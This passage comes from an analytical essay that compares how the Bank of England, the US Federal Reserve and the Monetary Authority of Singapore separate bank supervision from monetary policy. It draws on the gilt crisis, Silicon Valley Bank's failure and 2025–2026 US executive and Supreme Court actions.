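The PRA had been a subsidiary of the Bank for two years when the government proposed to end that status. HM Treasury's *Bank of England Bill* (2015) praised the PRA's record but said that making it fully part of the Bank would bring further benefits, mainly through shared knowledge and analysis. Mark Carney, who had succeeded King as Governor, wanted supervision to be integrated into the central bank, not run by a separate agency within it.

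Andrew Bailey, then the PRA's chief executive and now the Governor, made a narrower case in the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2015). He supported the change because it would simplify how the Bank was run, and said it would not change regulation or supervision. Harriett Baldwin, the minister who took the bill through the House of Commons, listed further benefits, according to Parallel Parliament's *Bank of England and Financial Services Bill (Third sitting) Debate* (2016). She said board members would no longer spend time on computers, pay and recruitment, and supervisors could build careers across the whole Bank. Supervision would also have the same legal standing as setting interest rates, so that staff and the public would stop regarding the Bank as a rate-setting body with other duties.

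Opponents asked what problem the change would solve. Sharkey called the minister's written explanation "very nearly weapons-grade corporate speak" and asked for examples of barriers between the PRA and the Bank. Kramer said the same senior people already served in both, so she thought it unlikely that information was failing to pass between them. She also said the PRA's distance from the Bank had made it willing to license new banks, which the Bank had long resisted doing.

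Lord Tunnicliffe, who had run a subsidiary himself, made the best case for keeping the PRA as a company. He argued that because it was a separate legal body, the Financial Policy Committee had to send it formal instructions instead of relying on private influence. Richard Burgon, speaking for the opposition in the Commons, added that a company can be liable in its own name, unlike a committee within a larger institution. Carrington answered that the FSA had been thoroughly independent and had still failed, and that the PRA had never faced a crisis on the scale of 2008.

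Andrew Tyrie, who chaired the Treasury Committee, put to Bailey a hypothetical dispute in which the PRA's chief executive wants to break up a banking group for evading the rules that protect its ordinary customers, and the chair of the Financial Policy Committee disagrees. The Governor chairs both that committee and the body that would take the PRA's decision. Bailey replied that the Governor already chaired the PRA's board and that everyone had to be clear "which hat we are wearing". He was correct that the reform did not create the overlap. But his answer relied on the self-discipline of the people involved and implied that the reform would do little for supervision itself.

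### How the Prudential Regulation Committee works

The PRA has not been a separate legal entity since 1 March 2017. Under the *Bank of England and Financial Services Act 2016*, the PRA "is the Bank of England", and the Bank may act as the PRA only through its Prudential Regulation Committee (PRC). Neither the Governor nor the Monetary Policy Committee, which sets interest rates, can overrule the PRC by issuing an order in the Bank's name.

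| PRC member | Seats | Who chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Governor and the deputy governors for financial stability, for markets and banking, and for prudential regulation | 4 | Sit because of their posts |
| One further member | 1 | Governor, with the Chancellor's approval |
| Chief executive of the FCA | 1 | Sits because of the post |
| External members | At least 6 | Chancellor |

Schedule 6A, which the *Bank of England and Financial Services Act 2016* added to the 1998 Act, contains the rules on external members. Before appointing one, the Chancellor must be satisfied that the person has relevant knowledge or experience and must consider any conflicting financial interests. Ministers, civil servants and external members of the Bank's other two policy committees are ineligible. External members serve three-year terms and can normally serve two. Their conditions of appointment must protect them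 from direction by the Bank or the Treasury. The Bank's governing board, the Court of Directors, can remove them only with the Chancellor's consent and on listed grounds such as bankruptcy, unfitness or missing three meetings without permission.

#### A decision on one bank

Suppose the property lender in the earlier ECB example is British, and its supervisors want it to hold more capital. If the case is important enough, it goes to the PRC. The chair must seek consensus first and call a vote only if that fails. The FCA's chief executive has to leave, because Schedule 6A bars that member from discussions about individual firms. If the committee has its minimum membership and everyone else is present, that leaves six external members and five insiders.

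If one external member is absent, the vote could be five to five, and the chair, normally the Governor, has the casting vote. A meeting legally requires only three people, two of whom can be insiders, although the PRC may set a higher quorum. On the membership list, the outsiders' majority of at least two is stronger than the majority of one on the old board, as Baldwin said, but the margin is thinner when the PRC decides about a particular bank.

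Most cases never reach the PRC. It must delegate the daily running of supervision to the deputy governor for prudential regulation, who is the PRA's chief executive, and it may delegate many other decisions to staff. The PRC must make rules and set the PRA's strategy itself. The Bank must publish what the PRC has delegated to the chief executive and on what terms.

#### Budget and levy

The firms that the PRA supervises fund it through an annual levy, which the PRC sets after consultation. The Bank may spend this income only on the PRA's work and must account for it separately. The chief executive drafts the budget and the PRC adopts it, but the Court of Directors must approve it. Part of the levy pays for services the PRA shares with the rest of the Bank, such as technology, finance and personnel. The Bank's external auditors check how the Bank divides those costs.

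The levy keeps the money separate but does not give supervisors full control over their resources. In its annual report, the Prudential Regulation Authority (2026) said it had cut its budgeted staff by 55 posts, or 4%, in the year to February 2026, and linked the cut to the Bank's shift towards long-term investment. The pace of the Bank's overhaul of its computer systems was also limiting some PRA projects. In 2016 Baldwin had presented moving computing decisions to the wider Bank as a way to free the PRC's time, but the move also made supervisors wait for the rest of the Bank.

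#### A yearly report on its own independence

At least once a year the PRC must report to the Chancellor on whether the PRA has adequate resources and how far it is independent of the Bank's other functions. In 2026 it concluded that both were satisfactory. As evidence of independence it listed safeguards, such as separate meetings and different external members, but gave no example of a disagreement. In 2015 George Kerevan, a member of the Treasury Committee, had asked whether a committee that overlapped so much with the Bank's leadership could credibly report on its own independence.

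Outsiders have little other evidence to judge by. The Monetary Policy Committee publishes its votes, but in 2015 Bailey opposed a legal duty to publish the PRC's minutes because the Bank would have to black out so much confidential information about firms. He was open to giving Parliament a summary. The 2016 Act let the National Audit Office, which audits public spending, examine the Bank. It also abolished an oversight committee made up only of the Bank's non-executive directors and gave its work to the whole Court, which includes the Governor and deputy governors.

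### How the design differs from the ECB's

| Feature | ECB | Bank of England |
|---|---|---|
| Final say on an important supervisory case | Governing Council, by not objecting | PRC |
| Rate-setters' power to block a decision | Yes | None |
| Head of supervision has a vote on interest rates | No | No |
| Chair of the rate-setters has a vote on supervision | On the Governing Council | In the chair of the PRC |
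| Supervisory budget | Governing Council decides; heads of supervision are consulted | PRC adopts; Court approves |
| Special rules on passing information to the monetary side | Detailed | None in the 2016 Act |

Britain separates supervisory decisions from monetary policy more cleanly than the ECB does. The ECB's supervisors draft decisions for the body that sets interest rates, whereas the PRC's decisions are final within the Bank. The PRC also includes outsiders, while the members of the ECB's Supervisory Board come from the ECB and the national authorities.

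The people are less separate. The Governor and the deputy governors for financial stability and for markets and banking sit on both the Prudential Regulation Committee (PRC) and the Monetary Policy Committee. The Governor also appoints one PRC member, and in 2017 Mark Carney chose Ben Broadbent, the deputy governor for monetary policy, who became the fourth person on both committees. The Bank of England's *Prudential Regulation Committee replaces PRA Board* (2017) quotes Carney as wanting to bring the two perspectives "even closer together". The law did not require the Governor to appoint a member of the Monetary Policy Committee, and by June 2026 a senior adviser from the PRA held the seat.

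That change brought the PRC into line with Paul Tucker's rule that most members of each policy committee should sit on no other. In 2017 only the six external members, half of the PRC, sat on neither of the Bank's other two policy committees. With the adviser in Broadbent's place, seven of the twelve members sit on neither. The Governor could reverse this with a single appointment, if the Chancellor approved.

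The Governor can influence the Prudential Regulation Committee without a veto. He chairs it, and the supervisors who prepare its cases work for the institution he runs. If he worried that a higher capital requirement for a property lender would reduce lending during a recession, he could say so at the meeting. The external members are the main check on him, but without published minutes, outsiders cannot tell how often they disagree with him.

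The Financial Policy Committee, which the Governor also chairs, has formal power over the PRA. It can make recommendations to the PRA or order it to use certain tools, such as limits on risky mortgages. The PRC acknowledges that this sometimes constrains its choices. In December 2025 the Financial Policy Committee lowered its benchmark for the banking system's capital needs from 14% to 13% of risk-weighted assets. The PRA supported the change and is reviewing parts of its rules in response.

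### The gilt crisis of 2022

The Bank's separate committees were publicly tested in the autumn of 2022, when the Bank had to buy government bonds, known as gilts, just as it was preparing to sell them. On 22 September the Monetary Policy Committee had voted to reduce the Bank's holdings by £80 billion over a year, to £758 billion, partly by selling about £10 billion of gilts a quarter. The sales were part of monetary policy and would help to bring down inflation, which was close to 10%.

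The next day the government announced large tax cuts without explaining how it would pay for them. Investors sold gilts, and the interest rate on 30-year gilts rose from below 4% to about 5% within days. Many pension schemes had invested in funds that borrowed money to buy long-dated gilts. As rates rose, these gilts lost value and lenders demanded more cash or collateral. The funds had to sell gilts to raise it, which pushed prices down further. Jon Cunliffe, then the deputy governor for financial stability, told Parliament that the funds might have had to sell at least £50 billion of gilts in a short time, in a market that had recently traded about £12 billion a day.

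On 28 September the Financial Policy Committee recommended action, and the Bank's executives began buying. The Treasury agreed to cover any loss. The Monetary Policy Committee did not vote on the purchases, but the Bank informed it of them, as an internal agreement between the committee and the executives required.

| Date | Action |
|---|---|
| 28 September 2022 | Bank offers to buy up to £5 billion of long-dated gilts each working day until 14 October, a maximum of £65 billion |
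| 28 September | Bank postpones the planned monetary sales, due to start on 3 October |
| 10 October | Bank raises the daily limit to £10 billion |
| 11 October | Bank adds inflation-linked gilts to the purchases |
| 14 October | Purchases end at a total of £19.3 billion |
| 1 November | Monetary sales begin, at first without long-dated gilts |
| 29 November to 12 January 2023 | Bank sells everything it bought in the crisis |

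From outside, the purchases looked like a reversal of monetary policy, because the Bank was offering to buy in a single day half as much as it had planned to sell in a quarter. The Bank said the purchases had a different purpose, and the way it carried them out supports this. It bought only the kinds of gilt that the funds were dumping and turned down offers when it thought the price too high. In the first eight auctions it could have bought £40 billion but bought only about £5 billion.

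The end date was the strictest part of the design. A pension industry body asked the Bank to continue until at least the end of October. On 11 October Bailey, by then the Governor, told the funds they had three days left, and he kept to the deadline. The Monetary Policy Committee left its £80 billion target unchanged and on 3 November raised interest rates by 0.75 percentage points, its largest increase in more than 30 years. The Bank made a profit when it sold the gilts.

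Financial stability did alter monetary policy a little, because the sales began four weeks late and initially left out long-dated gilts. The Bank's executives decided on the delay, rather than the committee that had voted for the sales. The formal separation also had less effect than the timetable suggests, since the Governor and three deputy governors sat on both committees. Ending the purchases was easier because the government changed course. The Prime Minister dismissed the Chancellor on the last day of purchases, and the new Chancellor cancelled most of the tax cuts three days later. If the market had still been falling in mid-October, the Bank would have had to choose between keeping to its deadline and protecting the stability of the pension funds.

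The crisis provides little evidence about the PRA, which supervised banks that lent to the funds but not the funds themselves. It is evidence about a different technique, giving an exceptional intervention its own purpose, authority, limit and end date so that outsiders can see whether the institution has kept to them.

### Silicon Valley Bank UK and the separation of resolution

British law requires a stricter separation elsewhere in the Bank, between supervision and resolution. Resolution means dealing with a failed bank, for example by selling it or making its investors bear the losses, so that its essential services continue. Supervisors may be slow to admit that a bank has failed, because the failure reflects badly on them. Resolution staff might prefer to act early, while the bank still has something to sell. Bailey told the Treasury Committee that mixing the two jobs risks "conflict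 and muddle".

EU law first required the Bank to separate resolution from supervision. The current provision, in the part of the 1998 Act headed *Prudential regulation*, no longer refers to EU law but still requires the Bank to keep its resolution work operationally independent of the PRA. The Treasury can no longer give the Bank directions on the matter. The Bank must publish its arrangements, which it does in its *Statement on operational independence of the resolution and supervision functions*. The Act imposes no equivalent duty to keep supervision operationally independent of monetary policy.

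In practice the two groups have separate chains of command. Bailey explained in 2015 that supervisors reported to him and resolution staff to Cunliffe. The two groups planned together for possible failures, but Bailey would take no part in a formal decision to use resolution powers. In an internal evaluation in 2018, the Bank of England looked for ways to help the two groups work together without breaching the separation.

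The Bank had to use these arrangements in March 2023. Silicon Valley Bank UK was a British subsidiary of the American bank, so it had its own capital and the PRA supervised it. On Friday 10 March, as the parent was failing, customers withdrew about £3 billion from the subsidiary, roughly 30% of its deposits. Under the Banking Act 2009, the PRA decides whether a bank is failing or likely to fail. The Bank, as resolution authority, then decides whether anything else could save it and whether using resolution powers would be in the public interest. The Bank must consult the PRA, the FCA and the Treasury.

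That evening the Bank announced that it intended to put the subsidiary into insolvency. It said the subsidiary had a limited presence in Britain and no functions critical to the financial system. Insured depositors would have received up to £85,000 each, and would have had to wait for the subsidiary's assets to be sold to recover any more. Many customers were young technology companies with far more than that in their accounts, and they warned that they would be unable to pay their staff.

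Early on Monday 13 March the Bank instead used its resolution powers to sell the subsidiary to HSBC for £1. Customers kept access to all their deposits, about £6.7 billion, and taxpayers paid nothing. Holders of some of the subsidiary's debt lost their investment, which is how the law is meant to work.

The structure worked quickly, and identifiable people were responsible for the decisions. It is harder to tell how independent supervision and resolution were of each other. By 2023 resolution staff reported to Dave Ramsden, the deputy governor for markets and banking, which keeps the head of supervision out of resolution decisions. But Ramsden also sits by law on the PRC, which supervises banks, and on the Monetary Policy Committee. The Governor is involved in both supervision and resolution. No public record shows the two sides disagreeing that weekend, so it is unclear how they would have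 settled a dispute.

The separation also could not protect the Bank from outside pressure. Ministers said publicly that the failure threatened the technology sector, which the government was trying to promote, and the Treasury changed the law to exempt the subsidiary from some rules for large banking groups. The Bank may have switched from insolvency to a sale simply because a buyer appeared. But an outsider cannot rule out that the government's concern for the customers made the Bank more willing to find a public interest in saving a bank it had called non-critical on Friday.

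Since then, a 2025 law has allowed the Bank of England to use money from the deposit insurance scheme, which banks fund, so that a small failing bank can be sold. The PRA has clarified what it expects from British branches of foreign banks, which, unlike this subsidiary, have no capital of their own. A new memorandum between the Treasury, the Bank and the PRA has replaced their 2017 agreement on planning for failures.

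### A growth objective inside the supervisor

Since August 2023 the PRA has also had a legal objective to help the British economy, and financial services in particular, compete internationally and grow. The PRC and its staff both promote growth and supervise firms, with no separation between the two jobs. The only protection is that growth is secondary to the safety of firms, and the PRA must pursue it only as far as is reasonably possible and in line with international standards. Bank of England's *IEO evaluation of the PRA's approach* (2024), an internal review, recommended making sure that staff throughout the PRA understood what they had to do for growth, which is the opposite of confining promotion to a separate department. By June 2026 the PRA was helping to run a "concierge service" for foreign firms setting up in Britain, and Woods (2026), then its chief executive, told a House of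 Lords committee that growth was a top priority for him and his colleagues. Regulation Tomorrow's *PRA publishes speech on the role of research in prudential regulation* (2026) summarises an official speech from the next month, which maintained that growth must not come at the expense of financial stability. Norman's *Braddick sets out banking watchdog vision with £2bn overhaul* (2026) reports that in October Woods's successor, Katharine Braddick, named growth as one of four priorities for the next decade, alongside resilience, innovation and transparency. She also proposed, with the FCA, to end the yearly certification of about 139,000 financial staff below senior management. Lighter checks may remove paperwork that never made a bank safer, but the people who judge that are now also accountable for growth. The growth objective was still secondary in late November 2026, when UK Parliament's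 *Financial Services and Markets Bill* (2026) was in committee in the House of Commons. Starling Insights' *UK Lords Issue Warning on Regulators' Accountability* (2026) reports that one clause of the bill would end the PRA's duty to take account of a set of regulatory principles, and that the Lords committee feared this would make its own scrutiny ineffective.

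## The Federal Reserve: two functions under one board

The Bank of England gives monetary policy and supervision separate committees, although several people sit on both. The US Federal Reserve separates the functions much less. All seven members of its Board of Governors vote on both bank rules and interest rates. In 2023, after the Federal Reserve had raised interest rates sharply, a bank it supervised collapsed. In 2025, the President claimed control of the Federal Reserve's supervision but not its monetary policy.

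### One board and twelve Reserve Banks

The Supreme Court's *Trump v. Cook* (2026) describes a system of twelve regional Reserve Banks, each owned by commercial banks in its region, under a Board in Washington. The President appoints the Board's governors to staggered 14-year terms with the Senate's consent, and may remove them only "for cause". The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets interest rates, consists of the seven governors and five Reserve Bank presidents, so at full strength the governors outnumber the presidents.

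| Feature | Arrangement at the Federal Reserve |
|---|---|
| Objectives | High employment and stable prices for monetary policy, sound banks for supervision; no law ranks them |
| Final decision-maker | The governors on supervision; the same governors and five Reserve Bank presidents on interest rates |
| Staff and reporting lines | Reserve Banks employ the examiners, who act on authority that the Board delegates |
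| Information | No legal barrier between the two functions |
| Budget | The Board sets its own, without Congress |
| Settlement of disputes | Majority vote of the governors |
| Outside accountability | Congress questions both functions; courts review only supervision |

Congress created the post of Vice Chair for Supervision in 2010. The Vice Chair recommends rules to the Board and oversees the examiners, but has only one of its seven votes. Unlike the Chair of the ECB's Supervisory Board, the Vice Chair also votes on interest rates. The President chooses one of the governors for a four-year term in the post, again with the Senate's consent. Daniel Tarullo, a former governor who led the Board's regulatory work, writes in *Can the Federal Reserve Be Split in Two?* (2025) that the law protects a governor's seat but does not specify whether the President may take away a leadership post.

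An examiner in San Francisco follows the Board's policy but works for the San Francisco Reserve Bank, whose president votes on interest rates one year in three. This resembles the ECB's divided reporting lines. In October 2026 Michelle Bowman, the current Vice Chair for Supervision, announced that supervision will be divided into five regions that follow state lines, each under one leader, according to *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision* (Berry, 2026). The change may weaken the Reserve Bank presidents' control over examiners.

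The Federal Reserve has no rules like the ECB's on which supervisory figures an economist may see. Its confidentiality rules mainly prevent disclosure to outsiders, and staff may use supervisory information when their work requires it. The Open Market Committee restricts access to its own papers more tightly. The formal limits therefore do more to keep supervisors from learning about coming interest rate decisions than to keep rate-setters from learning about weak banks. In any case, the governors, like those at the ECB, use what they learn as supervisors when they vote on interest rates.

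Both functions also share a budget. The Board funds itself by charging the Reserve Banks. Large banks pay fees to cover the cost of their supervision, but the money goes to the Treasury, so the fees give supervisors no income of their own.

Courts do treat the two functions differently. A federal appeals court held in 1929 that judges could not review the Federal Reserve's monetary policy, and Tarullo notes that no court has seriously questioned the ruling. But banks can challenge the Fed's regulations and enforcement orders in court, as they can any other agency's.

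### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank took deposits mainly from technology companies and their investors. Its assets tripled from $71 billion at the end of 2019 to $211 billion two years later, and it put much of the money into long-dated government-backed bonds. Between March 2022 and February 2023 the Federal Reserve raised its interest rate by 4.5 percentage points, which reduced the value of those bonds. By the end of 2022 the bank had unrealised losses of $15 billion on bonds it planned to hold to maturity, nearly as much as its $16 billion of capital.

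On 8 March 2023 the bank announced that it had sold $21 billion of other bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and wanted to raise capital. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day and were expected to withdraw another $100 billion the day after. Regulators closed the bank on 10 March.

#### What the review blamed

Michael Barr, then Vice Chair for Supervision, led the Federal Reserve's review, published on 28 April 2023. The review blamed the bank's directors and managers, who had removed protection against rising interest rates to support short-term profits. It found that supervisors had not grasped how vulnerable the bank was becoming as it grew, and had not made it fix known problems quickly enough. It also blamed the Board, which had loosened its requirements for banks of this size after Congress relaxed the law in 2018. A change in supervisory policy had also made examiners less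 assertive, and some felt they needed more evidence before they could act.

When the bank failed, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as comparable banks. In 2020, 2021 and 2022, examiners noted weaknesses in how it managed interest rate risk, but they issued no formal finding on that risk until November 2022. They were planning to lower the bank's rating for that risk when it collapsed.

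The review was unusually frank, but Barr was judging his own department, and the policies he criticised came mostly from his predecessor's time. Bowman, then an ordinary governor, objected that the other governors had not reviewed the report before publication. The regulators now in office favour a different diagnosis, that examiners had become too preoccupied with processes, according to *How Trump's bank regulators are paring back supervision*, a 2026 Reuters report in the Miami Herald. Silicon Valley Bank's record is consistent with either account, since its supervisors made many criticisms but were late to issue a finding on the bank's exposure to interest rates.

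#### Whether combining the functions mattered

The case of Silicon Valley Bank casts doubt on the claim that combining monetary policy and supervision gives a central bank better information. The Federal Reserve had published forecasts of higher interest rates before it began to raise them, yet its main stress test of large banks in 2022 assumed that short-term rates would stay near zero. Silicon Valley Bank was not yet subject to the test, but the assumption suggests that supervisors had taken little account of their colleagues' plans. Staff briefed the governors on the effect of rising rates on some banks, including Silicon Valley Bank, in mid-February 2023, eleven months after the first increase, although no legal barrier prevented an earlier briefing.

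There is little evidence of the opposite danger, that concerns about one function distorted decisions in the other. The review attributes the supervisors' slowness to their own habits and policies, not to pressure from rate-setters. The rate-setters had raised rates faster than at any time since the early 1980s, which is hard to reconcile with a wish to spare the banks.

The next decision is more ambiguous. On 7 March Jerome Powell, then the chair, told Congress that the Federal Reserve might speed up its rate rises. On 22 March it raised the rate by only a quarter of a percentage point, and Powell said that the committee had considered a pause. He explained that frightened banks would lend less, which would have some of the effect of a rate rise. That reason would matter even to a central bank concerned only with inflation.

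The combination also helped less with emergency lending than it had with the Bank of New York in 1985. Silicon Valley Bank had arranged only about $5 billion of collateral with the Federal Reserve and could not move more in time. On 12 March, with the Treasury's approval, the Federal Reserve opened a programme that lent to other banks for up to a year against government-backed bonds. It accepted the bonds at face value, ignoring the losses that higher rates had caused, so banks could raise cash without selling at a loss. Like the Bank of England's gilt purchases, the programme was a separate rescue tool, so the Federal Reserve did not have to use monetary policy for the rescue and could keep raising rates. It stopped making new loans under the programme in March 2024.

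Signature Bank, which failed on 12 March 2023, and First Republic, which failed on 1 May, offer a rough comparison with Silicon Valley Bank. Their main federal supervisor was the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which does not set interest rates. The FDIC admitted that it could have acted sooner at Signature. These cases make it hard to blame Silicon Valley Bank's failure on combining monetary policy and supervision, though three failures cannot settle a question that economists have studied with much larger samples, some drawn from Federal Reserve data. Having both functions in one institution gave the Federal Reserve an opportunity to share information between them, which it used badly.

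### The executive order of February 2025

Since the Reagan administration, government departments have had to send important draft regulations to the White House budget office for review. Independent agencies such as the Federal Reserve were exempt until President Trump signed Executive Order 14215 on 18 February 2025. The order also gave the budget office's director power over these agencies' budgets and let him set performance standards for their heads, according to Global Relay's *‘Ensuring Accountability for All Agencies’ paves the way for court fights*.

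The White House order *Ensuring Accountability for All Agencies* treats the Federal Reserve as two bodies. It applies to the Board only for activities "directly related to its supervision and regulation of financial institutions". It does not apply to the Board or the Open Market Committee "in its conduct of monetary policy".

#### What is hard to classify

Emergency lending fits neither category well. The 2023 programme was neither an interest rate decision nor supervision, but it made higher rates easier for banks to bear. The Treasury has had to approve such programmes since 2010, so elected officials already had some control over them before the order.

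A similar problem arises with the accounts that give financial firms access to the Federal Reserve's payment system. Tarullo considers decisions about these accounts closer to monetary policy than ordinary supervision, yet courts review those decisions. A column in American Banker argued that a 2026 executive order on "skinny accounts", a limited version for financial technology firms, put confidence in the Federal Reserve's independence at risk.

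Capital rules are regulation, but they can also affect monetary policy. *Fed Moves to Finalize Bank Capital Plan Tied to Treasuries* (Bloomberg, November 2025) reports a plan to ease the leverage requirement for the largest banks, which had complained that it limited how many government bonds they could hold. If banks buy more bonds, the government may pay less to borrow, and the market through which the central bank carries out its policy may work better. The ECB's 2020 leverage exemption had a similar double purpose, but a law specified when rate-setters could call for it. Todd Baker of Columbia University told Reuters that rules that facilitate monetary policy deserve the same protection as the Board's other work.

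Staff and money are also hard to divide between supervision and monetary policy. A Reserve Bank president manages examiners and helps set interest rates. The Board's lawyers may advise on both a bank merger and an emergency loan. If the White House cut the legal budget, citing supervision as the reason, monetary policy would lose lawyers too.

#### Dismissing half a governor

Tarullo identifies a deeper problem with enforcement. A President usually gets officials to follow orders because he can dismiss them, but each governor uses one seat for both functions. As a critic quoted by Insurance Journal (2025) put it, governors "cannot be half-fired, half-empowered". Suppose a governor votes against looser capital rules and against lower interest rates, and the President dismisses her, citing only the capital rules. He has also removed a vote on interest rates. To protect monetary policy, a court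 would have to determine which vote was the real reason, and the President would have a strong incentive to cite the permitted one.

In August 2025, Trump tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, a governor, over allegations that she had committed mortgage fraud before joining the Board. She denied the allegations and sued. On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled five to four that she could stay in office during the lawsuit. It held that she was entitled to notice of the charges and a chance to answer them, and that governors' legal protection from dismissal was constitutional. It did not decide whether the allegations were true or would justify dismissal.

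In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided the same day, the Court let Presidents dismiss the heads of other independent agencies at will (Fortune, 2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) describes the Federal Reserve as the only exception so far.

The Court justified the exception by the long history of protecting monetary policy from politics, but the exception protects governors in all their work, including supervision. The Court upheld the Federal Reserve's existing enforcement powers and added in a footnote that Congress might not be able to give the Federal Reserve new regulatory powers "attenuated from monetary policy". In dissent, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether all the existing powers were connected to monetary policy and, if not, whether the Court was tolerating them only because they were old, and both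 questions remain open. Campbell (2026), in *What comes next for the Fed's regulatory independence?*, expects the discrepancies between the two rulings to lead to further challenges.

#### Control without dismissal

The administration had other ways to influence supervision. Barr gave up the post of Vice Chair for Supervision in early 2025, under pressure from the incoming administration, but remained a governor. He said a long legal fight over the post would distract the Federal Reserve. Trump replaced him with Bowman, who said at her confirmation hearing that April that she agreed with the order (Roland, 2025, *US Fed nominee prepared to submit rules to OMB for approval*).

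Reuters reporters Schroeder and Prentice found that Board officials had asked other independent regulators whether they would resist the order together, and that the Board had not submitted any rules for review by 26 March 2026. Four months earlier, however, Bloomberg had reported that officials from the Federal Reserve and other agencies had sent the leverage plan to the White House.

Joint rulemaking may explain the contradiction. The Federal Reserve writes many capital rules with the FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, another bank supervisor. American Banker's *FDIC sends draft leverage ratio rule to OIRA for review* describes a filing by the FDIC alone. Board Stewardship's *US Bank Regulators Advance Proposal For New Basel Capital Rules* reports that the other two agencies filed for a package of international capital standards and the Federal Reserve did not. The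 White House could therefore review a rule that the Federal Reserve helped write without the Federal Reserve acknowledging a duty to submit rules. In 2026 the three agencies told Congress's auditor, the GAO, that the White House had classified their joint rule on community banks' leverage as significant.

The Treasury also applied pressure directly. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the department would set the direction of policy and prevent any single regulator from holding up reform. In October 2025 Treasury officials wanted the agencies to publish a proposal defining unsafe banking practices before a speech he was due to give. Federal Reserve officials refused because they wanted more time to examine the legal risks. On other matters the Federal Reserve followed the administration's priorities. It dropped its work on climate risk and stopped assessing banks' reputational risk.

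Staff changes may have more lasting effects. Bowman plans to cut supervision and regulation staff by about 30%, according to The Daily Herald's *As Fed leashes bank examiners, Wall Street pushes for more wins*. In March 2026 Randall Guynn, a lawyer who had represented large banks, became director of supervision, a job that career staff had held since at least 1977. That month the agencies also proposed easing capital rules. Officials said this would increase lending, but Axios' *Wall Street cops propose new slate of easier big bank rules* (2026) warned that it could leave banks with less capital to absorb shocks.

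Kevin Warsh, who succeeded Powell as chair in 2026, accepts much of the administration's distinction. In a January article quoted by DLA Piper, he wrote that the Federal Reserve was not "owed any particular deference" on bank supervision, and that claiming independence there weakened the case for independence in monetary policy. Powell stayed on as a governor. Warsh, Bowman, Powell, Barr and Cook all voted on bank rules on 29 July, according to the Federal Reserve's voting record. The leadership changes have therefore given the administration more influence over supervision, but its opponents remain on the Board.

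These events show that separating two functions can make it easier for a government to take over one and leave the other alone. The order could exempt interest-rate decisions because monetary policy already had its own name, committee and body of law. That exemption made control of supervision less alarming to investors, who might have resisted an attack on the whole institution. Sharing a board gave supervisors some protection, because the law secures a governor's seat for both kinds of work. If Congress had put supervision under a separate board inside the Federal Reserve, the *Slaughter* ruling might well have let the President dismiss its members at will. Separating two functions therefore requires protecting the tenure and budget of each, rather than relying on the prestige of the stronger one to protect both.

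Tarullo argues instead that if courts protected only monetary policy, the Federal Reserve might have to give up regulation altogether to keep its interest rate decisions independent. Vigna (2026), in *The Federal Reserve's not-quite-as-independent independence*, likewise describes the Fed's regulatory role as a possible way for the President to gain influence over it.

### Should supervisors answer to elected officials?

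The administration's case is partly constitutional. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Reins in Independent Agencies* (2025) argues that the Constitution gives all executive power to the President, so the officials who use it must answer to him and, through him, to voters. Sibert's view that supervisors should be more strictly accountable than rate-setters does not depend on that reading. Central coordination could also stop regulators from issuing conflicting rules. Critics of the Federal Reserve say its insular culture contributed to the failure of Silicon Valley Bank, so its independence did not guarantee competence.

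Scott Alvarez, formerly the Federal Reserve's general counsel, told Reuters that political control lets banks with influence in the administration get their way. An administration also has a reason to loosen supervision before an election, because this can increase lending right away, while the losses may appear years later under another government. Policy may also swing with each change of President. Some bankers already expect a backlash if the Democrats win the White House in 2028, so even the banks that benefit from lighter supervision cannot count on it lasting. The Basel Core Principles rule out government interference in a supervisor's operations.

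Voters also need to see what officials have done in order to hold them accountable. They can do so with capital rules, which agencies publish in draft and open to comment. But examinations are confidential, so a President could press for leniency towards a particular bank without voters ever learning of it. The argument for elected control is therefore much stronger for general rules than for decisions on individual banks. The two are sometimes hard to separate, because a general policy can change what examiners may do at every bank. In 2025, for example, the Treasury pressed the Federal Reserve to speed up a change that narrowed the grounds on which examiners may criticise banks.

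## The Monetary Authority of Singapore: supervising and developing a financial centre

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) is the country's central bank and supervises its banks, insurers and securities firms. It answers to elected politicians, because a government minister has long chaired its board. The law also requires it to develop Singapore as an international financial centre. Britain's PRA has a growth objective too, but MAS has whole departments for developing the industry, grant funding and published growth targets. MAS comes closer than any other major central bank to being a body that both promotes and oversees one industry.

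### Four objects and one ranking

Before 1970 several government departments did the work of a central bank. Parliament combined these tasks in MAS, which opened on 1 January 1971. It took on insurance regulation in 1977 and securities regulation in 1984, according to the National Archives of Singapore's *Monetary Authority of Singapore*. The Law Revision Commission's *Monetary Authority of Singapore Act* (1999), with amendments up to 2021, gives MAS four principal objects:

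- stable prices that support sustainable growth
- a sound and reputable financial centre, and financial stability
- prudent and effective management of the country's foreign reserves
- the growth of Singapore as an internationally competitive financial centre

The version of the *Monetary Authority of Singapore Act* (1999) in force from 2007, available on Singapore Statutes Online, listed nearly the same four objects without ranking them. Since 15 August 2017, section 4(1A) has required MAS to act on the basis that the second object "prevails over" the fourth, so MAS must reject a measure that would attract business but make the financial system less sound.

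The ranking leaves out stable prices, so the Act does not settle conflicts between monetary policy and supervision. The ranking also depends on someone at MAS recognising that soundness and growth conflict, and section 4(1A) does not require MAS to record or publish how it resolves the conflict. The word "reputable" makes the ranking harder to apply, because a good reputation is a commercial asset as well as a sign of safety.

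Growth can also be a reason to use a supervisory power. Under section 4 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2022, as reproduced by LawPlayer, MAS may require a financial firm to obtain approval if its operations affect Singapore's development as a financial centre, and may refuse approval without giving reasons.

### Who develops the sector and who supervises it

One deputy managing director of MAS leads financial supervision and another leads markets and development. Both report to the managing director, who runs MAS day to day and answers to the board.

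| Feature | Arrangement at MAS |
|---|---|
| Objectives | Soundness prevails over growth; stable prices are unranked |
| Final decision-maker | Managing director on daily business; a board committee on major policy |
| Staff and reporting lines | Separate deputies for supervision and development, under one managing director |
| Information | No barrier in the Act between supervisors and developers |
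| Budget | One budget, which the President approves, and a separate development fund |
| Settlement of disputes | No special procedure in the Act |
| Outside accountability | Parliament questions the minister in charge of MAS |

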